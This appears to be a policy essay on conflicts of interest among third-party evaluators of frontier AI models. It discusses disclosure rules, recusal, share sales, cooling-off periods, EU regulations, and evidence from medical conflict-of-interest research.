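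Evaluators' own confidentiality rules may cause a similar problem. METR sorts information, including its relationships with labs and its funding, into six levels from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A tie could in principle be assigned a level that keeps it out of a report. An evaluator can most safely prevent this before signing an agreement with a lab, while it can still insist on the right to disclose the agreement's existence and main terms.

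An evaluator can declare a job application, interview or offer because each has a date, whereas hopes of a job are too vague to declare. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, but the question did not cover the talks. METR apparently disclosed them anyway, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures for them. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

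Rules on family interests usually cover only a spouse and dependent children. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. The siblings' father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these ties. Extending the questions to parents, siblings and anyone in the same household would cover most of them. Evaluators should have to declare only what they already know, since few people can demand to see a brother's investments.

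Evaluators should also declare donations to their organisations. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, has accepted them, according to The Decoder. Brundage told the publication that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees' savings often depend on the value of their employer's shares, so readers should know whether an evaluator accepts such donations.

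### How much money and how far back

The US Public Health Service, whose agencies include the National Institutes of Health, has the best-known disclosure threshold. Its rule applies only to research it funds, which excludes most AI evaluations, but universities and companies have built its terms into their own policies. Researchers must tell their institution about pay and shares from a publicly traded company if their pay over the previous 12 months plus the current value of their shares is more than $5,000. For a private company, they must disclose pay above $5,000 and shares of any value. Nested Knowledge, which makes software for reviewing research, has the same limit in its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, which also covers "an equity interest of any value" in a private company.

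Private shares have no market price, so a rule is easier to apply if it requires evaluators to disclose them whatever their value. But under such a rule, an evaluator with $4,000 of a lab's shares and no other income from the lab must declare them the day before the lab goes public but not the day after, even though the shares have become easier to sell.

A $5,000 disclosure limit is cautious for financial interests. If a critical finding lowered the share price by 2%, someone with $5,000 of shares would lose $100. But the limit could miss an unpaid adviser who receives computing time worth $200,000 a year through the role. An evaluating body could keep the limit for shares in listed companies and require people to declare all posts and all gifts of computing or access, whatever their value.

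The look-back period, the time before the evaluation that a declaration covers, varies more than the threshold. AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period. The PHS rule covers 12 months of pay, the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36, and the journal *PNAS* covers 48. An evaluator who received the last payment from a $60,000 consultancy 14 months ago would have to declare it under both journal rules but not under the PHS rule.

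Any of these periods would probably have covered the researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR, since he wrote about the move in September 2025 and the report appeared the following May. Thirty-six months seems reasonable for AI evaluation. Someone who left a lab three years ago worked on models that have since become obsolete, but may still be loyal to its methods or its staff. A long period also does little harm, because a person who declares an old job can usually still do the work. Evaluators should disclose any shares they still own, however long ago they received them.

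### Who receives the declaration, and when

The evaluating body needs the fullest version of a disclosure because it decides who may work on what. USAID's *Sample Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024), written for outside evaluators of US foreign aid, covers facts that could lead "reasonable third parties" to doubt an evaluator's independence. The evaluator reports these facts and agency managers decide whether to disqualify the person or require recusal, so evaluators don't have to decide whether they are biased.

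University approval of outside work is weak evidence that anyone has considered the conflict with an evaluation, because universities are often checking something else, such as how much time the work takes. Stanford, for example, limits full-time faculty to 13 days of consulting per quarter. A professor who advises a lab for ten days is within the limit, regardless of how much the lab pays or which models the professor evaluates.

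Research policies are more relevant. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to disclose certain financial interests so that the university can determine whether they create a conflict or the appearance of one. It also advises, "When in doubt, disclose." MIT puts the Public Health Service (PHS) requirements in a separate addendum, so the rules for a researcher depend partly on who funds the work.

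The lab being evaluated also has a legitimate reason to know about evaluators' ties to its rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator with a part-time post at one of those developers might have seen that information before Anthropic redacted it.

Readers need enough detail to judge the tie but not a copy of someone's bank statement. The PHS rule has institutions report the value of an interest in ranges, such as $5,000 to $9,999, and evaluators could do the same. One workable division is:

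| Fact | For the evaluating body | For the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from a lab | Exact amount, dates and duties | Range, dates and role |
| Equity | Number of shares or options, and vesting dates | Name of the lab and range of value |
| Job talks | Every application, interview or offer, as it happens | Any that overlapped with the evaluation |
| Relative's job or shares | Relationship, lab and role | Relationship and lab |
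| Computing credits and access | The full agreement | Value, length of access and the lab's rights over the text |

Evaluators should make the first declaration before they start. The American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles*, written for evaluators of public programmes, call for disclosing both actual conflicts and the appearance of a conflict beforehand. Western Sydney University's *Conflict of Interest Checklist* (2026) has everyone involved in a process declare an actual, potential, perceived or nil conflict before it begins. The nil option is useful because a blank could mean either that the person has no ties or that they forgot to answer.

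PHS-funded researchers must update their declarations every year and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. A 30-day deadline is too slow for many model evaluations. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it access for ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who received a job offer on the first of those days could wait until the tests were over and still meet the deadline. For work this short, evaluators should report a change within a day or two and confirm their declarations again just before publication.

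### Where the declaration appears

METR has put its disclosures in different places. Its review of Anthropic's risk report mentioned the non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic's veto in an appendix. The Mythos 5.1 summary opens with a "Note on independence", which states that METR worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. A short note at the top is better because many people read only the first page, and any long list of ties can go at the end. The note in that summary covers the agreement between the two organisations, but readers also need to know about the individual evaluators' ties, which an unpaid agreement does not rule out.

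Among recent reporting templates, AEF-1's checklist has the clearest fields for evaluators' ties, despite its gaps. The STREAM standard, to which METR staff also contributed, mainly covers evidence that a test was rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, includes the evaluation's purpose and the context of use it represents. Those details help a reader interpret a score but not judge the interests of the person who produced it. A discussion summarised by UK AISI left open how flexible a template for third-party evaluators should be. A field for ties could stay the same across very different evaluations, because a job offer matters in much the same way whether the test covers hacking or biology.

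The main AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, collect authors' recent employers and collaborators to avoid assigning a paper to a reviewer who is too close to it. Readers do not see that list. The NeurIPS paper template also requires authors to declare funding and competing interests, which it defines as "related financial activities outside the submitted work". Authors put this declaration in the acknowledgements of the final paper but leave it out of the anonymous version that reviewers see. None of these rules apply to an evaluation that appears only in a system card or on a website.

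### What an affiliation leaves out

Some reports give only the authors' affiliations. Suppose an author line reads "University A and Lab B". The author might be a professor with $1 million of Lab B's shares, or a student who spent a summer there and owns nothing. The line also has no dates, so a reader cannot tell whether either post has ended.

It also leaves out which employer paid for the work. If Lab B paid for the professor's time, the lab funded an evaluation by its own employee, but if University A paid, the post at Lab B is an outside interest. Yue found that many author lines omit the company.

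A listed affiliation may not mean that the institution supports the work. The AI Evaluator Forum lists its signatories' affiliations "for identification only", and Brundage and colleagues note that authorship of their auditing proposal does not imply endorsement by anyone's organisation. The forum's letter lists Brundage's post at AVERI but not his fellowship at IFP or his advisory roles. His AVERI post is enough to identify him, but a declaration of interests would have to include the other roles too.

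### How disclosure affects advisers and readers

A full declaration can still fail to protect the reader, and in some experiments it made matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each guesser received advice from another volunteer who had seen the jar close up. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers wanted a high guess knew about this incentive, and the rest did not. The averages, to the nearest dollar, were:

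| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Guess | Guess below advice by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| High guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice by $3 more than those who didn't. But their advisers had raised it by $4, so the guesses ended up about $1 higher than without disclosure. As a result, advisers earned more and guessers earned less. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, or may exaggerate to cancel out the discount they expect.

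These advisers were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect, and they could not refuse the incentive. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice, and those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it and give less biased advice. This is a strong reason to collect declarations before choosing the team, when a person can still turn down a consultancy or a place on the evaluation, rather than at publication, when it is too late to avoid the conflict.

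*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Someone reading an evaluation alone probably feels little of this pressure, but an official meeting the evaluator in person may feel much more. The evaluating body should therefore send officials the declaration before they meet.

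Expert readers do not reliably adjust for disclosed conflicts either. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial with 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal. Reviewers who received the authors' declarations rated the papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. The difference was not significant. The right adjustment may have been small in many cases, but the result would have been the same if reviewers had ignored serious conflicts.

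Other readers trust a report less because of a tie, without looking closely at the work. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, and they marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. An evaluator should therefore disclose what the person with the tie did in the evaluation. If that person did the scoring, for example, readers can check the scoring more closely instead of dismissing the whole report.

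### A model statement

The two statements below describe the same invented evaluation of a model from Lab X. The weak statement is true but vague. "Several AI companies" may or may not include Lab X, "support" could mean money or a login, and the closing assurance is of little use. The model statement has no assurance, and someone else could check nearly every fact in it.

| Weak | Model |
|---|---|
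| The authors are affiliated with University A and have worked with several AI companies. Lab X provided support for this evaluation. The authors take independence seriously, and these relationships did not influence their findings. | Ana Lind, who scored the transcripts, consulted for Lab X until March 2025, earning $20,000–$40,000. Her husband works for Lab Y, a competitor, and owns shares in it. She owns no lab shares and has discussed no lab jobs since this work began. University A paid for her time. Lab X gave us $40,000 in computing credits and could redact our report but not block it. The other two authors have had no personal ties to labs for 36 months. We confirmed this on 1 December 2026. |

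## Deciding when an evaluator must step aside, sell shares or wait

Ana Lind, the invented evaluator in the model statement, consulted for Lab X until March 2025 and scored the transcripts of its model the following year. Readers can take her consulting into account, but someone at the evaluating body first had to decide that she could score the transcripts. The body could have given her a smaller role, kept her off the evaluation or asked her to wait longer. If she had owned shares in Lab X, it could also have asked her to sell them.

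### Three rules on who may take part

Apollo Research has the shortest rule. It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest in an organization we are evaluating" from that evaluation, but the person can still work on other labs' models. The published rule sets no minimum amount, so even a small shareholding could count. Apollo does not define a financial interest or say who decides whether someone has one. A salary from the lab counts, but a job application might not, and loyalty to a former team does not because it isn't financial.

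Brundage and colleagues write that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. They relax this in a footnote because many experts on frontier AI own lab equity, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Under the relaxed rule, only the lead auditor must hold no direct equity in the audited company. The lead also discloses any indirect conflicts, and the other team members disclose any equity they hold.

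The same proposal recommends cooling-off periods, which are fixed waits for people moving between a lab and an auditing organisation in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent lab employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

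The European Union's rule is stricter about jobs but more lenient about shares. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes anyone who works for, or has a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. A professor with a part-time job at one lab therefore cannot join the panel, even to advise on another lab's model.

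Read literally, the call would also exclude an expert who pays for a chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. The law behind it, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), avoids this problem by referring to relationships that "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft of the regulation required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers.

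The call also imposed the ban from the day a candidate applied, whereas the regulation imposes it during the term of office. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) dates the announcement of the panel to 1 June 2026. To apply, a researcher with a lab contract therefore had to give it up more than eight months before the panel was announced.

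Candidates must declare shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company in the field, or shares that carry at least 5% of its votes. These shares do not automatically exclude a candidate, because Commission officials decide case by case whether a declared interest is a conflict. In principle, officials could admit someone with €2 million of a lab's shares to the panel but would have to reject someone with a €5,000 consulting contract. On drug advisory committees, members who owned part of the sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favour, which gives little support for treating shares so much more leniently than contracts.

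### Experts whom the Commission appoints to test models

The panel mainly advises. When the Commission wants to test a general-purpose model itself, it can appoint outside experts under a separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The experts may get as much access to the model as the lab's own employees, including to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

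The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts between the expert and the assessed lab, or any other provider, over "at least the 12 months prior" to the evaluation. The regulation does not impose a one-year cooling-off period, so officials decide whether a contract from six months ago should exclude an expert.

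Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. If a change in their circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, the Commission may end the appointment. The assessed lab may object to an expert, but its objection is a ground for dismissal only if the lab proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. With a lower standard, labs could get rid of demanding evaluators by raising doubts about them.

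The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators. If testing a model could affect a member's impartiality in a task they are already doing for the panel, the Commission's rules require someone else to take over that task. For example, an expert who has just tested a model should probably not advise the panel on whether the test was adequate.

Most evaluators work for labs or alongside them, and the EU rules for these evaluators are less settled than for those who work for the Commission. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, tentatively planned for July 2026, on how independent and qualified evaluators must be when labs engage them under the EU's code of practice.

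The table applies each rule to four people who want to help evaluate Lab X. Where a rule does not cover a case, the evaluating body could still exclude the person on other grounds.

| Person | Apollo Research | Brundage and colleagues | EU scientific panel | Experts testing models for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works part-time at Lab X | Recused | Not independent | Excluded | Counts against them |
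| Owns $50,000 of Lab X shares | Recused | Cannot lead, and must disclose the shares | Declares the shares, and officials decide | Declares the shares, and officials decide |
| Works part-time at Lab Y, a rival | Not covered | Must disclose the job | Excluded | Counts against them |
| Left Lab X six months ago and owns no shares | Not covered | Waits for an unspecified period or takes a narrow role | Eligible, but declares the old job | Officials consider the old job |

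No rule is strictest in every row. Apollo's rule is strict about money but does not cover recent former employees, who may know and like the people whose work they would be judging. The panel's rule is strict about current jobs at any lab but lets officials decide what to do about shares. An evaluating body could combine the two by excluding current employees and shareholders of the assessed lab. It would still need rules for former employees and for employees of rival labs.

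### Stepping aside from part of an evaluation

Recusal need not cover the whole evaluation. When the Commission finds that a panel member has a conflict, it can refuse the appointment or restrict what the member does. It may exclude them from certain meetings or from drafting an opinion, or bar them from discussing and voting on particular items. A model evaluation divides just as easily into designing the tests, running them, interpreting the results and signing off.

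A person with lab experience is often most useful when the team is designing tests, because they know how the lab trains its models and where its safeguards are likely to be weak. They can also do unnoticed damage at this stage, since a test the team never runs produces no suspicious score. They could suggest tests and criticise the plan while a colleague with no ties to the lab makes the choices. They should put their suggestions in writing so that the colleague can see whether they steered the team away from any subject.

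Running the tests is the safest task to give an evaluator with a conflict of interest, provided the team has already set the tools, token budget and number of attempts. The evaluator then has few decisions to make, and a colleague can use the logs to check what they did. If something goes wrong during testing, the colleague should decide whether to change the plan.

Interpretation includes scoring doubtful attempts and judging what the results mean. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, an evaluator with a conflict of interest could have run all the tests without harm, but should not have decided which successes to reject or whether to reduce the token budget afterwards.

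At sign-off, the lead evaluator approves the wording and takes responsibility for the conclusion. People with a tie to the assessed lab should have no part in this, and they should not see the draft before the lab does. For a tie of medium risk, such as past consulting fees, the evaluating body could divide the work like this:

| Task | The person with the tie may | A colleague without a tie must |
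|---|---|---|
| Design | Suggest tests and criticise the plan in writing | Choose the tests, tools and budget |
| Running the tests | Operate the software under the fixed plan | Approve any change and check the logs |
| Interpretation | Answer technical questions in writing | Score doubtful attempts and judge the results |
| Sign-off | Do nothing | Approve the wording and sign the report |

This division fails if the person with the tie manages the colleague. A junior researcher may hesitate to overrule someone who decides on their promotion, even if that person never opens the draft. A director with a serious tie should therefore also hand over supervision of the evaluation, ideally to a board member or an outside reviewer. The division also fails if the colleague is in charge only in name. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might lend its name to an audit while a subcontractor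 does all the work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

A current employee of the assessed lab shouldn't do any of these tasks for an evaluation that claims to be independent. They can answer the evaluators' questions as lab staff, and readers will then know that the answers came from the lab.

### Shares that an evaluator can sell

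Evaluators who take a smaller role but keep their shares have savings that depend on the lab as much as before. Selling the shares ends that dependence. Barnes, who runs METR, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity "to minimize real or perceived CoI [conflict of interest] with METR's work". She would have sold sooner, but she only had occasional opportunities. OpenAI also did not allow her to donate the shares, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee.

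In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Such a pledge reduces the personal stake but does not remove it. An evaluator who owned $1 million of a lab's shares and had pledged 80% of them would personally lose $4,000 instead of $20,000 by publishing a finding that lowered the share price by 2%. The charities would lose the other $16,000, and someone who gives away most of their wealth probably cares about that too.

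If an evaluator cannot sell shares in a private lab in time, the evaluating body can keep them off evaluations of that lab or give them a narrow technical role. It should not accept a promise to sell later instead. Until the sale, the evaluator still gains from a higher share price, and may care about the price even more because the sale is close.

Anthropic's decision to go public has made it easier for its shareholders to sell, though not immediately. Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An amended filing lists later dates when holders may be able to resell more of their restricted shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026).

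An employee with $1 million of shares who sold the full 10% would still have $900,000. A 2% fall in the price would then cost them $18,000 instead of $20,000, so the first day of trading hardly changed their conflict of interest. The dates when they can sell the rest matter more. If the employee leaves to join an evaluator, the evaluator can find out those dates and keep them off Anthropic's models until they have sold their remaining shares.

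Selling shares to qualify for an evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic's offer price was $83, and *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) gives the first trading price as $111.50, about 34% higher. Someone who had sold $1 million of shares at the offer price would have missed a gain of about $343,000. The sale could equally have spared them a loss, but few people will ignore a sum that large. Evaluators should therefore know the rule before they accept the job.

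If the developer is publicly listed, an evaluator who has seen an unreleased model fail a safety test may know something that would move the share price, and selling on that knowledge could be insider trading. Evaluators therefore need to sell before they receive confidential access. If they have already seen the results, it is safer to stop work on the evaluation and keep the shares until lawyers confirm that they may sell.

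### Shares held through funds and other companies

Indirect holdings are harder to avoid now that Anthropic is listed. Revell reports that index funds, including those in Americans' 401(k) retirement plans, could soon hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues had already noted that an auditor may own part of a lab through an exchange-traded fund or another company, but left the detailed rules for such cases to future work.

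An evaluator's stake in a lab through an index fund is usually small. If an evaluator has $200,000 in a fund that invests 2% of its money in the assessed lab, their indirect stake is $4,000, and a 2% fall in the lab's shares would cost them $80. A rule that made people sell such funds would exclude almost anyone with a pension, for very little benefit. A fund that invests only in AI companies can create a much larger stake. If 30% of it were in the assessed lab, the same $200,000 would include a $60,000 stake, which is more than many people own directly.

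Shares in a lab's large investors need more care. Dina reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Google also develops frontier models, so an evaluator of Anthropic's model who owns Google shares has a stake in both Anthropic and a competitor. A bad result could reduce the value of Google's investment but bring customers to its own model, Gemini. Nobody can be sure which effect would be larger, so the evaluating body cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it favours Anthropic.

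A reasonable rule would exempt broad funds that the evaluator does not manage, and treat AI-focused funds as if the evaluator owned the underlying shares directly. Lead evaluators should not own shares in any company with a large stake in the lab being assessed, such as 10% or more. The 10% threshold is a judgement call, but it would cover both Amazon and Google in Anthropic's case.

### The debate over paying safety staff in shares

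The people inside a lab who judge whether a model is safe to release usually own shares in the lab. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that labs could easily avoid this extreme conflict of interest by paying these evaluators in cash instead.

One argument for letting evaluators hold shares is that a shareholder's warning is more convincing because it costs them money. A reply to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* accepts that equity would let honest evaluators send this costly signal. Its writer would see a good case for normal pay with equity if every risk evaluator had complete integrity, but still prefers cash given how AI companies actually are.

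The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate why the signal may not be worth having. Two groups of evaluators each judge 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, and the group with shares is more reluctant to warn.

| | Evaluators without shares | Evaluators with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models they approve | 95 | 97 |
| Unsafe models they approve | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that a model they warn about is unsafe | 94% | 95% |
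| Chance that a model they approve is safe | 83% | 71% |

A shareholder's warning is slightly more reliable here, at 95% compared with 94% for an evaluator without shares. But shareholders approve twice as many unsafe models, so their approval is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The signal would be more useful if people listened only to warnings that went against the speaker's own interests, but the lab would then miss more dangers.

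Lab employees who defend holding equity also argue that money is a small part of the pressure on them. Their friends, colleagues and status depend on the company too, and being paid in cash instead would not change that. This is a fair point, and the auditing experiments support it, but it is a reason to address those pressures as well, not to add a financial one. Some employees say they never think about their shares when they argue for costly safety measures, but the same experiments are a reason to doubt such assurances.

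Another objection is that giving up equity could hurt recruitment, because equity is a large part of pay at labs. If safety staff gave it up without getting more cash, talented people might choose other work at the same company. Replacing the equity with cash avoids this but is expensive for a young company. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it at least can now afford to replace more equity with cash. Some shareholders also plan to give away most of the money from their shares, and would have less to donate if they gave up equity.

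Paying in cash rather than shares makes the most sense for someone with a side appointment. A professor who works at a lab one day a week already has a salary and doesn't need shares to stay loyal to the company. If the lab pays a fixed fee, the professor can end the financial tie by resigning, without waiting until they are allowed to sell shares. They would still have to stay out of independent evaluations of that lab while they held the post.

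### How long to wait after leaving a lab

Selling shares removes the financial conflict, but a former employee may still feel loyal to old colleagues or be asked to judge their own past work. Cooling-off periods address both problems. Brundage and colleagues call them standard in finance but do not propose how long they should last in AI.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The firm loses the client, so it has a reason to worry about where its staff go next. Someone who moves the other way, from a company to its auditor, may not help audit any period in which they worked at the company.

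The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, uses a longer period. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) says that EMA committee members and experts must not have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. This includes consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or pay. Ana Lind's consultancy ended about 20 months before her report, so the same rule for AI would have excluded her, while a one-year rule would have let her take part.

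Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wants the EU to phase in stricter conflict-of-interest rules for people who test AI models for the Commission. Until 2 August 2028, they could come straight from a lab, because so few candidates are qualified. After that date, a conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. A relationship from 12 to 36 months earlier would count only if it was with the lab being assessed, and it would not necessarily disqualify them.

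The Commission did not adopt this timetable, but its final regulation requires declarations of interest, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, and lets the Commission end an appointment. The regulation has no equivalent of his proposed 12-month ban on taking a job with a provider after the appointment. He wanted the ban to stop experts from writing favourable reports to earn future jobs.

When the European Commission brings a case against a lab, outside lawyers and technical experts working for the lab may see confidential documents in the file. If one of them takes a job with that lab or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, both the expert and the lab must tell the Commission. Evaluators would find a similar duty easier to accept than a ban, because they could still take the job. It could also be easier to enforce, because California, where many AI companies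 are based, voids most contracts that stop people from working for another employer.

Twelve months seems a sensible wait before someone leads an evaluation of their former lab. A three-year wait suits medicine better than AI, because a drug may take a decade to develop and a former employee could easily end up evaluating a project they worked on. AI models and knowledge of how labs work go out of date much faster, so a three-year wait would waste much of what makes former employees useful.

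However, a waiting period alone does not stop people from judging their own work. A lab may still be using a researcher's method for detecting deception four years after they designed it. The American rule about the audited period offers a better solution than a longer wait. The researcher would never evaluate a model or method they helped build, but could evaluate the lab's other work after 12 months.

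When someone moves from an evaluator to a lab, the most dangerous time is before the move, while they are discussing a job and still writing the report. They should leave the evaluation as soon as serious talks begin. If they didn't disclose the talks immediately, a colleague should check the decisions they made in the meantime. Where the law allows it, requiring people to wait a year after a major evaluation before joining a lab would be a stronger safeguard, but the evaluator would have to pay enough to keep staff who could earn far more at a lab.

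### Would strict rules leave too few evaluators?

How many qualified people a rule excludes depends largely on whether it covers every lab or only the assessed one.

Suppose a country has 30 people qualified to evaluate frontier models. Twelve have a tie to some lab, and five of those have a tie to the lab being assessed. Excluding everyone with a tie to any lab leaves 18 evaluators, while excluding only those with a tie to the assessed lab leaves 25. The broader ban removes seven more people, none of whom has a known tie to the lab whose model they would be testing.

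The length of the waiting period matters too. Suppose all 12 ties are jobs, and four people still work at a lab, two left within the past year, three left between one and two years ago, and three left between two and three years ago. At the assessed lab alone, two people still work there and one left in each of those three periods.

| Who is excluded | People left if the rule covers only the assessed lab | People left if it covers every lab |
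|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 28 | 26 |
| Current employees and those who left within 1 year | 27 | 24 |
| Current employees and those who left within 2 years | 26 | 21 |
| Current employees and those who left within 3 years | 25 | 18 |

Extending the wait from one year to three excludes two more people if the rule covers only the assessed lab, and six more if it covers every lab. Uuk's proposal for the period after August 2028 would keep 24 people, but the Commission would have to look closely at two of them because they left the assessed lab between one and three years ago.

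A pool can have enough evaluators overall but too few in one subject. Perhaps only four of the 30 know enough biology to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and three of those four have ties to labs, one of them to the lab being assessed. A ban on any tie would leave one biologist, who might be ill or busy, while a ban only on ties to the assessed lab would leave three.

If four labs release models in the same month and each evaluation needs five people, the country needs 20 evaluators, two more than the 18 without ties. The evaluating bodies could fill the last two places with people whose only tie is to a lab other than the one being evaluated. Because these two have a stake in a rival, they should have a narrow role like those above and leave the scoring and sign-off to others.

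The EU panel gives some evidence that a strict rule can leave enough candidates. The Commission filled all 60 places despite excluding everyone with a current job or relevant contract at an AI provider. It also had to choose at least four-fifths of the members from the EU and a few neighbouring countries, with no more than three from any one country. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in academia. Seven names on the list also appear on the auditing proposal, including that of Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. His membership shows that a ban on current ties can still admit people who have worked at the labs.

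But serving on an advisory panel takes much less time than testing a model for weeks, and the panel's members can keep their main jobs. Its success in recruiting does not prove that 60 people are ready to do hands-on evaluations, or that the same people would have applied if the Commission had also banned shares and recent employment. If an evaluating body finds too few candidates, it should first narrow any ban on ties to all labs so that it covers only the lab being assessed, then give limited tasks to people with weaker ties. It should keep the rules for the person who signs the report, even if it has to wait for someone suitable, because one qualified lead without ties can supervise several specialists who have them.

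## Checking declarations and limiting the lab's choice of evaluator

The rules on stepping aside, selling shares and waiting all depend on evaluators declaring their ties. An evaluator may forget a tie, think it irrelevant or hide it, and readers can detect the omission only by comparing the declaration with a record that another party keeps.

US medicine has such a record. Drug and device companies must report what they give doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, whose records start in August 2013. It covers every payment or gift worth more than $10, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review.

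### What doctors leave out

*Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan et al., 2021) reviewed 40 studies that compared doctors' declarations with payment records, mostly from Open Payments. It estimated that 66% of authors with recorded payments had not declared them in full. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 8% to 99% because the studies covered different groups and counted omissions differently, so the average is a poor guide to any one profession.

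Many of the undeclared payments were small. Doctors failed to declare an estimated 79% of payments but only 33% of the money, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. They often left out meals and travel, and usually said that the payment had seemed irrelevant. Nine of the studies checked whether undeclared payments were relevant, and in the median study 45% were related to the work, directly or indirectly. An evaluating body that asks only for "relevant" ties should expect similar mistakes.

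Doctors leave out large payments too. *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors* (Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues, 2022) checked 118 doctors who had published clinical trials in two leading US journals. Companies had paid 106 of them, and 86 of those had left something out of their disclosures. The 23 best-paid doctors had received $6.32 million in total and had not declared $3 million of it. Declarations of no ties are no more reliable. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) found that Open Payments listed payments to 81 of the 149 eye-care guideline authors who had declared nothing.

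*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2026) covers the 165 authors of presentations at two annual meetings of a US surgical society who had each received more than $10,000 from companies over the previous two years. About half had declared no tie, including some who wrote that they had no "relevant" ties. Among those who did declare a tie, 45% had left out at least one company. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025) had already reported that one author who declared nothing at the first of these meetings had received over $868,000.

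A mismatch with the database does not prove that the doctor is at fault. Open Payments credits Madan, one of the three surgeons, with payments that probably went to someone else with the same name, and nobody has corrected the entry. The database also omits trainees and foreign doctors, so the surgeons could check only 683 of 1,588 authors. They did not look for stock options or relatives' jobs, so they probably missed some ties. Matching took so much work that they do not recommend it to medical societies and would rather have authors declare properly.

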